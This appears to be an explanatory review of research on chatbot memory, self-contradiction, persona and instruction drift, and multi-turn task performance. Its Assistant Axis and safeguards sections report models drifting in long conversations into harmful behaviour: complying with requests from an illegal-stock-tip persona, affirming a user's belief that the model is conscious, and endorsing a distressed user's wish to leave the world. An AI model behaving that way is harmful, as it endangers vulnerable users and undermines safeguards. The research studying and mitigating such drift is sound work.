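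These rates are uncertain because people often disagree about what counts as a contradiction. When Finch and colleagues scored one set of human labels for self-contradiction against another, the F1 score was only 44.3 out of 100. Against the human labels, the DECODE detector scored 31.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 20.7. Both flagged more than twice as many replies as the human judges. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never reported a contradiction would have been right about 94% of the time.

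Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with EVA and PLATO and found a somewhat lower rate, roughly one contradiction per conversation. The average conversation had about 30 exchanges, each a message and a reply. Of the contradictions, 54% were with earlier parts of the conversation, 18% came from confusing the two speakers, and 16% were within a single reply.

### Later language models

The first version of ChatGPT did much better than earlier models. In the 2024 collection, Sato and colleagues labelled 113 of its replies as contradictory and 3,685 as consistent, compared with 1,956 and 1,413 for BlenderBot 2. The gap is large, but they had selected replies that looked contradictory from both models, so the counts don't show how often either one normally contradicts itself.

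Smaller models of the time were poor at detecting contradictions without training on the task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, tested several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a set of dialogues, about half of them contradictory. Mistral-7B was right 63.8% of the time before training and 97.4% afterwards. The second figure may be misleading because ChatGPT had written the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from older datasets of human conversation. A model could therefore have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. The whole-history detector had failed in a similar way on DECODE.

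Researchers still use these datasets. *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on agreement between a chatbot's profile and its replies, describes later systems that combine Dialogue NLI's approach with unlikelihood training or with separate memories. But the contradiction rates above come from chatbots released by 2022, so they can't be used to estimate how often models from 2025 and 2026 contradict themselves. Tests of those newer models cover narrower cases, such as GPT-5's detection of contradictions in VISTA and GPT-5.1's claims about a secret word in Hangman.

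## Long context windows and external memory, 2021 to 2026

BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens of a conversation. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) tested how much this limit matters when people return to a conversation after a break. In their dataset, Multi-Session Chat, two online workers play the same characters over as many as five sessions of up to 14 utterances each, as if hours or days had passed between sessions. Other workers summarised each session so that whoever resumed the conversation could catch up.

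The researchers extended the input of the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to 1,024 tokens, trained it on these conversations and varied what it received about earlier sessions. The table gives its perplexity on the fifth session:

| Information about earlier sessions | Whole session | Opening message only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.30 | 10.46 |
| Original text | 9.08 | 7.94 |
| Summary written by people | 8.96 | 7.77 |
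| Summary written by a model | 9.00 | 7.81 |

Giving the model earlier sessions hardly changed how predictable messages were on average over a whole session, but it made opening messages much easier to predict, because people often began with a topic from the previous session. Summaries of the earlier sessions worked slightly better than the original text, perhaps because they always fitted into the model's input. By the fourth session, the original text was too long to fit for 80% of replies.

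Xu and colleagues also built two external memories, which store text outside the model's input and add parts of it when needed. One stored earlier sessions in full, and the other stored summaries. In both, a retriever scored the stored items against the current conversation and passed the highest-scoring ones to the generator. When people held a fifth session with each chatbot, 14.5% of the original BlenderBot's replies referred to the user's own topics, compared with 22.5% for the version with 1,024 tokens and 33.8% for one with stored summaries. Users rated the three chatbots 3.14, 3.47 and 3.65 out of 5, respectively. They recorded whether a reply referred to such a topic, but not whether it got the facts right.

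A retrieval memory keeps everything, but the retriever must still find the right item. Xu and colleagues wrote that such a memory essentially never forgets, however long the conversation becomes. Their experiment barely tested the retriever's ability to find the right item, because it had at most four earlier sessions and the retriever returned at least three items.

### When a conversation outgrows the window

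Context windows grew quickly after that. Developers had often trained transformers on inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, but by 2023 some models accepted 100,000, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). A window that large can hold the full text of a long conversation.

Regular users can still fill a large window. The longer histories in LongMemEval, a memory test from 2024, contain 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, or 3,000 tokens per session. If a window holds $W$ tokens, the developer reserves $r$ of them for instructions and the reply, and the user adds $s$ tokens a day, the whole history fits for

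$$D=\left\lfloor\frac{W-r}{s}\right\rfloor$$

days. With 8,000 tokens reserved, this gives:

| Context window | One session a day | Three sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 40 days | 13 days |
| 200,000 tokens | 64 days | 21 days |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 330 days | 110 days |

The amount of computation can become a problem before the window is full. Self-attention requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so 330 sessions need about 109,000 times as much computation as one. Programs can save and reuse the results for earlier text, but each new token still attends to all of it.

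### Position and distraction

A model may also fail to use text that fits in its context window. Liu and colleagues gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were on related subjects. Models did best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received none. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with no passages. A version with a context window four times as large did no better on inputs that fitted in both windows.

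Newer models depend less on position in some tests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long text or in the middle. The surrounding text consisted of similar problems, with or without worked solutions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle:

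| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −26 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −20 |

Each figure is based on only 50 problems per position, so small differences may be due to chance. The test is also harder than a conversation, where the user's latest question is always at the end. When Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token texts, every model came within 4 points of its normal accuracy. Their analysis of mistakes is more relevant to chatbots. Among the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A chatbot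 could similarly confuse a user's current plan with one she described a month earlier.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that deep transformers are inevitably weaker in the middle of their input. In a small model, the middle grew weaker relative to the end over the first 100 training steps. But several models in the table lost almost nothing among solved problems, so training can evidently compensate on at least some tasks.

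### Four designs for external memory

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an external memory as a set of key-value pairs. The value is text for the model to read, and the program uses the key to find it. The program creates pairs from each session (indexing), looks for those that match a new message (retrieval) and puts their values into the model's input (reading).

Suppose a user tells a chatbot in January that she lives in Leeds and asks for a gym near her home. In May, she asks how to cancel her broadband, because she gets the keys to her new house in Bristol on Friday. In September, she asks for a dentist near her home. If she has had one session a day, a 128,000-token window no longer contains either earlier message, so the chatbot needs external memory to recommend a dentist in Bristol.

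A **running summary** is a short text that a language model rewrites after each session. If $X_t$ is the text of session $t$, the new summary is

$$S_t=f(S_{t-1},X_t).$$

The model's input stays short no matter how long the user keeps chatting. But the program never returns to the original sessions, so any fact that one summary leaves out is lost for good.

Retrieval over stored turns keeps the original wording of a conversation. The program splits the history into rounds, each made up of a user message and its reply. It then finds the rounds most similar to the new message and adds them to the model's input, usually with their dates.

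A memory of **extracted facts** stores short statements such as "lives in Leeds". After each session, a language model lists new facts, compares them with similar ones in the store, and adds, replaces or deletes entries. Xu, Gou and colleagues built an early system that extracts facts about the speakers and keeps updating them, described in *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory*. Replacing a fact can introduce an error or lose information. If the program changes Leeds to Bristol as soon as the user mentions the keys, the entry is wrong until Friday, and afterwards the program has no record of where she lived in January. Some newer systems therefore also keep a history, such as the timeline of events in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026).

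**Compaction** leaves the conversation untouched until the context window is nearly full, then replaces the oldest part with a summary and keeps the most recent turns word for word. If it reduces 100,000 tokens to 5,000, the summary has one token for every 20 in the original. Compaction can remove instructions about how the chatbot should behave.

Each design can fail to produce the right city:

| Design | How the chatbot could still use Leeds | How it could have no city at all |
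|---|---|---|
| Running summary | The May update mentions the broadband but not the house | A later update drops her home to make room for other topics |
| Retrieval over stored turns | The request for a gym near her home resembles the new message more than the broadband question does | Neither message ranks high enough |
| Extracted facts | The program misses the hint about the house, or adds Bristol without removing Leeds | The program deletes Leeds but does not save Bristol |
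| Compaction | The summary includes her statement about Leeds but not the hint | The summary mentions a move but not the destination |

Wu and colleagues compared several of these choices on histories of 1.5 million tokens. Replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts generally led to worse answers because it removed details, although short facts helped with questions that combined several sessions. The best design kept the original rounds and used extracted facts only to help find them. When GPT-4o read the five best matches, this design raised its accuracy from 61.5% to 65.7%.

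They also had a language model work out which dates a question referred to, so that the program could ignore sessions from other dates. This improved retrieval for questions about time, but it would not help in the dentist example, because the user's message mentions no date. Finding the right text also does not guarantee a right answer. When GPT-4o received exactly the relevant sessions, its accuracy still varied by up to 10 points depending on how the text was formatted and whether the model took notes before answering.

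### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

*Agent Zero Memory* calls LoCoMo and LongMemEval the most widely used public tests of long-term conversational memory. Maharana, Lee and colleagues created LoCoMo for *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) by having two language models converse as different characters, each with a personality and a timeline of life events. People then corrected inconsistencies. In the first version, the conversations averaged 300 turns and 9,000 tokens over up to 35 sessions.

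Some LoCoMo questions require a single fact, while others require combining facts, reasoning about dates or using general knowledge. Adversarial questions are about things the conversation never mentioned, and models that read long histories often invented answers to them. The models originally tested scored 56% below people overall and 73% below them on questions about time.

Scores from 2026 are not comparable with those from 2024 because the grading method changed. The original test used F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Bristol", the answer "She moved to Bristol in May" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.29. Later tests, such as those in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), use a language model to mark each answer right or wrong, and it would probably mark this one right.

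Many researchers also leave out the adversarial questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) did so and used 1,540 of the 1,986 questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) left them out because most of the methods it compared do not support them. A system can therefore get a high score without showing that it recognises when it has no memory of something. A conversation of 9,000 tokens also fits easily into a current model's context window, so LoCoMo does not test what happens when a history is too long for the window.

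LongMemEval uses longer histories. Wu and colleagues wrote 500 questions and hid the necessary facts in conversations between a user and an assistant. The user often reveals a fact indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance instead of saying she has bought a car. The questions cover single facts, facts combined from several sessions, dates, facts that have changed and facts the user never gave. The shorter version adds unrelated sessions to the relevant ones, for a total of about 115,000 tokens.

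GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions and 60.6% when it received the whole history. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, also from 2024, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Emergence AI's *State of the Art Results in Agentic Memory* reports that OpenAI's later model o3 scored 76% with the whole history, compared with 64% for GPT-4o. On average, o3 took 19 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took about 10.

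Wu and colleagues also tested the memory features of two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, in August 2024, using 97 questions and short histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Coze answered 33.0% correctly with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o read the same histories in full, it scored 91.8%, so the memory features must have caused most of the errors. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts, while Coze often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly.

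In June 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of a ChatGPT memory system called Dreaming, which updates stored memories as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). In principle, such a system could change "moving to Bristol on Friday" to "lives in Bristol" a week later.

In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, the journalist Andrew Grush (2026) reports that outdated memories still cause problems. Almost six months after a pretend exercise, he asked an assistant about real investments, and it told him how much a fake stock he had "bought" was now worth. He also warns that assistants may store a new editing rule without deleting the old one and then switch between them. One user's experience cannot show how common such errors are.

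Newer tests concentrate on facts that change. *MemOps* (2026) tests each operation on a memory separately, so researchers can tell whether a system failed to notice a change, record it or use it. The conversations in *MemConflict* (2026) also include similar facts about people or things connected with the user. To take an invented example, if the user's brother moves to York, the chatbot should not start looking for dentists there for the user.

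### Using a fact without being asked

Most of these questions are direct requests for a fact, such as "Where do I live now?" A request for a dentist near home is harder, because the chatbot first has to realise that it needs the user's address. Other requests contain no hint of which earlier message matters. If someone who once complained about cat hair on the sofa asks for flowers for the living room, a good answer leaves out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A search for text similar to "flowers for the living room" may not find the message about the sofa.

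*Locomo-Plus* (2026) compared these abilities as conversations grew longer, using 100 cases of each kind. Models continued to recall single facts well, but their recall of events spread over time declined steadily. Their ability to apply relevant earlier information without being asked about it collapsed. *UTILMEM* (2026) tests a similar ability with longer writing tasks that require the model to combine hints from several sessions and ignore others on similar subjects.

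The cat example comes from *Hy-MultiTurn*, for which Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 Chinese test conversations of 12 to 76 turns. They based the tests on six kinds of failure found in real conversations with a chatbot, including neglecting an early fact, using an outdated value and misunderstanding what "it" refers to. In the cat test, dozens of turns about subjects such as skincare and yoga separate the mention of cat hair from the request for flowers. A reply that recommends lilies scores zero, whatever else it gets right.

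Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its replies across all six kinds of test. This is a strict standard, since the average conversation has 30 requirements. A model that met each one independently 97% of the time would meet all 30 in about 40% of replies. Ye and colleagues also chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so users would see a lower failure rate in ordinary conversations.

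## Changes of persona and forgotten instructions, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot can lose track not only of what the user has told it but also of how it should behave. Developers usually set an LLM's behaviour with a system prompt, which is text at the start of the model's input that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt can describe a character, as the written profiles of 2018 did, or give an instruction such as "Always reply in French."

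In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long models follow their system prompts. They wrote 100 prompts, each with a program that scored obedience from 0 to 1, so they needed no human judges. They had two copies of a model converse for eight exchanges, each copy with its own system prompt. They then returned to each exchange, replaced the first copy's message with a test question and had the second copy answer it. For a prompt that told the model to answer in French, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

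In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, given randomly paired prompts, the copies followed their own prompts less and less. They also began to follow each other's prompts, which they could infer only from the messages they received. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight exchanges. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, called the effect persona drift, but many of the prompts, like the French one, have nothing to do with character.

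### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$. If the prompt consists of the first $|s|$ tokens, its share of the attention is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\alpha_{t,i}.$$

In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the prompt's share of attention, $\pi(t)$, stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If the model spread its attention evenly, $\pi(t)$ would equal $|s|/t$ and fall smoothly with every token. A 100-token prompt would then have 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000.

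They explained this with a simplified transformer. The vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the prompt's tokens point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. The model generates tokens from mixtures of earlier ones, so these stay near the cone, but the user's tokens can point in any direction and widen it. The theory is better at predicting that the cone widens than how quickly. It guarantees that random user tokens fill the whole space only once there are more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. For the larger Llama 2, that means more than 32,768 tokens, about eight times its context window.

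Their remedy, split-softmax, forces the model to attend more to the prompt. It replaces each attention weight with

$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the prompt,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. The new weights still sum to one. If the prompt has 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20%, and everything else shares the remaining 80%.

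Making the model follow its prompt more closely lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so Li and colleagues compared methods at equal losses of accuracy. Overall, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later but used up much of the context window. The experiment used only five system prompts.

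Split-softmax works, which shows that attention to the prompt affects how well a model follows it, but extra attention might help regardless of what caused the drift. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had only observed drift and attention decay together. They had also measured the two in models of different sizes.

Later experiments suggest that length alone is not the cause. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested an AI agent with an assigned persona. Increasing the number of repeated exchanges from 1 to 15 did not make the agent more likely to fail. Failure depended on whether the system-level text describing the persona was still in the agent's input, and the agent never failed in the 46 tests where it was. A chatbot that seems to have forgotten an instruction may therefore no longer have it in its input, for example because compaction removed it.

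*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models kept to their assigned characters less well as dialogues grew longer. The decline was steeper when the user wanted help with a task than when the conversation was about the character.

### The Assistant Axis

An LLM with no system prompt to forget can still drift from its default character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, and those from one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

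The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model removed responses that did not play the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one vector $r_k$ for each role, and did the same for the default assistant to get $a$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant and the average of the $K$ roles:

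$$v=a-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k.$$

A reply's position on this axis indicates how much the model is acting like its default character. In a separate analysis of how the roles differed, which did not use this formula, the direction of greatest variation was similar to this axis in all three models.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing Qwen away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on a human identity. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but after the push it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

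The researchers then had each model hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion about AI. Other LLMs played the users. In coding and writing, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy and philosophy, all three models drifted well outside that range, whichever LLM played the user. The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so loss of attention to a system prompt cannot explain the drift.

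The user's latest message was the best predictor of a model's position on the axis. Its meaning, as measured by a separate language model, explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. Technical questions, requests for edits and practical instructions kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. Such messages are common in therapy and philosophy conversations. The finding does not rule out an effect of earlier turns, because each message also responds to the conversation so far.

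A model can also move back into the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock tips and consistently complied with harmful requests. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

### Safeguards and activation capping

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

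Lu and colleagues produced similar failures in simulated conversations. As a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned worried relatives, Qwen went from answering cautiously to calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama ended by endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A model's position on the axis in one reply correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers in the next. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

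To keep a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for its position on the axis. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ has length 1, activation capping replaces $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The method worked only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once, such as 8 of Qwen's 64.

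Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it doesn't measure gradual drift. The evidence on drift comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models gave more careful answers to the same user messages. In one, the capped Qwen no longer reinforced the user's belief that it was conscious when the user pressed the point. None of the three models tested was among the best of its time.

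### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. In such a session, a model may take many steps between user messages, such as reading a file or running a program.

To avoid disturbing a session, the researchers copied it up to a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question and discarded the copy. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. If $\bar J_p$ is the average score on question $p$ from a set $P$, the drift gap is

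$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left(\bar J_p^{\text{filler}}-\bar J_p^{\text{session}}\right).$$

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. The main questions were about the model's experience of coding. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say it has no preferences after filler, but choose Python and explain why after hours of coding.

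Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models would drift. Compaction did not reset the models, as the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 across 169 compactions in the full collection.

### Length, measure or model?

Lu and colleagues found that models stayed in character while coding, whereas Ding and colleagues found that most did not. Session length is the obvious explanation, but drift in the long sessions usually began early. The table shows the gap for four Anthropic models after different numbers of steps:

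| Steps | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had drifted by step 25, and the gap grew little after step 100. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real session, so the drift did not depend on a particular history building up.

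The choice of model matters more. Llama 3.3 70B, which Lu and colleagues also tested, had a gap of −0.03, which agrees with their result. But Qwen 3 32B, which stayed in range during their coding conversations, had a positive gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47. Because both studies tested Qwen, the choice of model cannot explain their different results for it.

The remaining difference is how the studies measured drift. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask something personal. A model could behave like an ordinary assistant while coding and still answer a personal question in a changed tone. Ding and colleagues also counted a stated preference as drift, although many users would see nothing wrong with a chatbot that says it likes Python. Direct questions about identity, such as "Who are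 you?", produced an average gap of 0.09 in six models that drifted, compared with 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user.

An experiment with Qwen also suggests that the two studies measured different things. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues pushed the model's activations back towards the assistant end of Lu's axis. Its position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. However, they changed only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had needed to change several.

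The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges' results were more consistent on which models drifted most. In September 2026, the main judge's scores showed a gap of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not always more stable.

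Ding and colleagues also ran a test that needed no judge, in which they told models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. After a real session, the four Anthropic models in the table broke this rule more often than after filler, and their typical responses were 1.5 to 10 times as long. Opus 4.1, in which the judge had found no drift, had the smallest rise in rule-breaking of the four but one of the largest increases in length. Several newer models still followed strict format rules almost perfectly.

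### Companions and conversations between models

A companion chatbot talks to the same person for weeks or months, so it has to stay in character and remember the relationship. *RealCompanion* (2026) summarises ANCHOR, a test of both abilities that used 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory set-ups. Models averaged 44.4% accuracy on the course of the shared history, and did little better than guessing when identifying the user's state from four options. None of the memory set-ups solved either problem.

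Asking a model about its persona can also give a misleading result. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still answered in line with their persona when asked directly, but drifted away from it in open conversation.

Conversations between two models can drift especially far because neither has a human's reasons to change the subject. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, often moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. An endpoint that conversations approach from many different starting points is called an attractor state. One plausible cause is that each copy adopts the other's tone and slightly intensifies it. In Li and colleagues' self-chats, the tested copy gradually adopted its partner's instructions, which gives this explanation some support.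 Such imitation may also have increased the drift they measured, so a model might drift less with a human user who keeps to a task.

### Reminders

The simplest remedy for drift is to remind the model of its role. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), periodic reminders drawn from a memory helped models play fictional characters better over 100-turn dialogues. In a game where other players accused and pressured the models, reminders reduced personality changes in three of four models. They did not help the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had changed little without reminders.

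Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange into coding sessions to remind the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and to show it how to answer with a bare command. This reminder raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 on the scale from 0 to 3. Unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as one about converting units, raised it to around 2, so part of the benefit came from the interruption itself. The rest is hard to interpret because the reminder instructed the model to deny having preferences and the judge gave higher scores for doing so. On output formats that the reminder did not mention, Sonnet 5 followed the rules 90.2% of the time after the reminder, 89.4% after the exchange about units, and 82.1% with neither.

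For all four Anthropic models tested, a reminder worked better in a recent user message than in the system prompt. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 with the reminder in the user message and 2.57 with it in the system prompt. This is consistent with recent text having more influence than an instruction at the start, but it does not show that attention decay is the reason.

Leins and colleagues compared the timing and content of reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's last few messages on 18 symptoms. Some conversations had reminders at fixed points, while others had them only when the ratings had moved too far from those at the first checkpoint. The content also varied:

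| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

Giving instructions only after signs of drift worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule. The content of the instructions made a much larger difference, but the comparison favoured the new ones. A model wrote them using the ratings for each symptom, with the goal of restoring the earlier values, and the researchers measured drift with the same ratings. A student could therefore score well by returning to its behaviour in the first four turns, even if that behaviour had been a poor portrayal of ADHD.

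Reminders also take up space in the model's input, and whoever writes them has to know in advance what the chatbot should be like. Training can make a persona more stable without reminders. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Leins and colleagues report reducing inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models for staying in character over whole conversations. This training requires access to a model's parameters, which most developers who build on commercial LLMs do not have.

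## Tasks revealed over several turns, 2025 to 2026

Users often explain what they want a piece at a time, because they have not thought it through or don't know which details matter. The chatbot then has to decide whether to answer at once or ask for more, and it may have to give up an answer when a new detail arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects performance by giving models the same task in one message and over several turns.

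The researchers took tasks from existing tests and split each into short statements, called shards, that each add one piece of information. In a sharded conversation, the user reveals at most one shard per turn, starting with the overall aim. In one school maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

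Before the last message, the answer appears to be 60/20, or 3 hours. Melting 2 snowballs every 15 minutes removes 8 an hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and the right answer is 60/12, or 5 hours. A chatbot that has already said 3 hours has to redo the calculation. If it only adjusts its earlier answer, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

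### The drop from one message to many

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling other programs, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece of the instruction, or shard, to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers did not tell the tested models that more details would follow.

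Every model did worse on every task in sharded conversations, with an average drop of 39% from its one-message score. The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, out of 100:

| Task | Original message | All shards in one message | Sharded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other programs | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
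| Maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column is a control in which the model received all the shards together as a bulleted list. Scores in this condition averaged 95.1% of the original across the 15 models, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm. Nearly all of the drop came from spreading the instructions over a conversation.

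The scoring also favored the sharded conversations. Where a task had a single right answer, the conversation ended as soon as the model gave it, so a model could make several wrong attempts and still get full marks. It had only one attempt when the whole task was given in one message.

Many turns alone do not cause the problem. In a seventh task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Earlier translations remain valid when a new sentence arrives, whereas a new detail such as a melting rate changes the whole answer. When new details can change the answer like this, two turns can be enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable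 with just two.

### Aptitude and unreliability

To find out whether the models had become less able or more erratic, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, they defined aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude measures how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability measures the gap between its best and worst runs. When models received an instruction through a sharded conversation instead of in one message, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst sharded runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues concluded that the models had mainly become less reliable.

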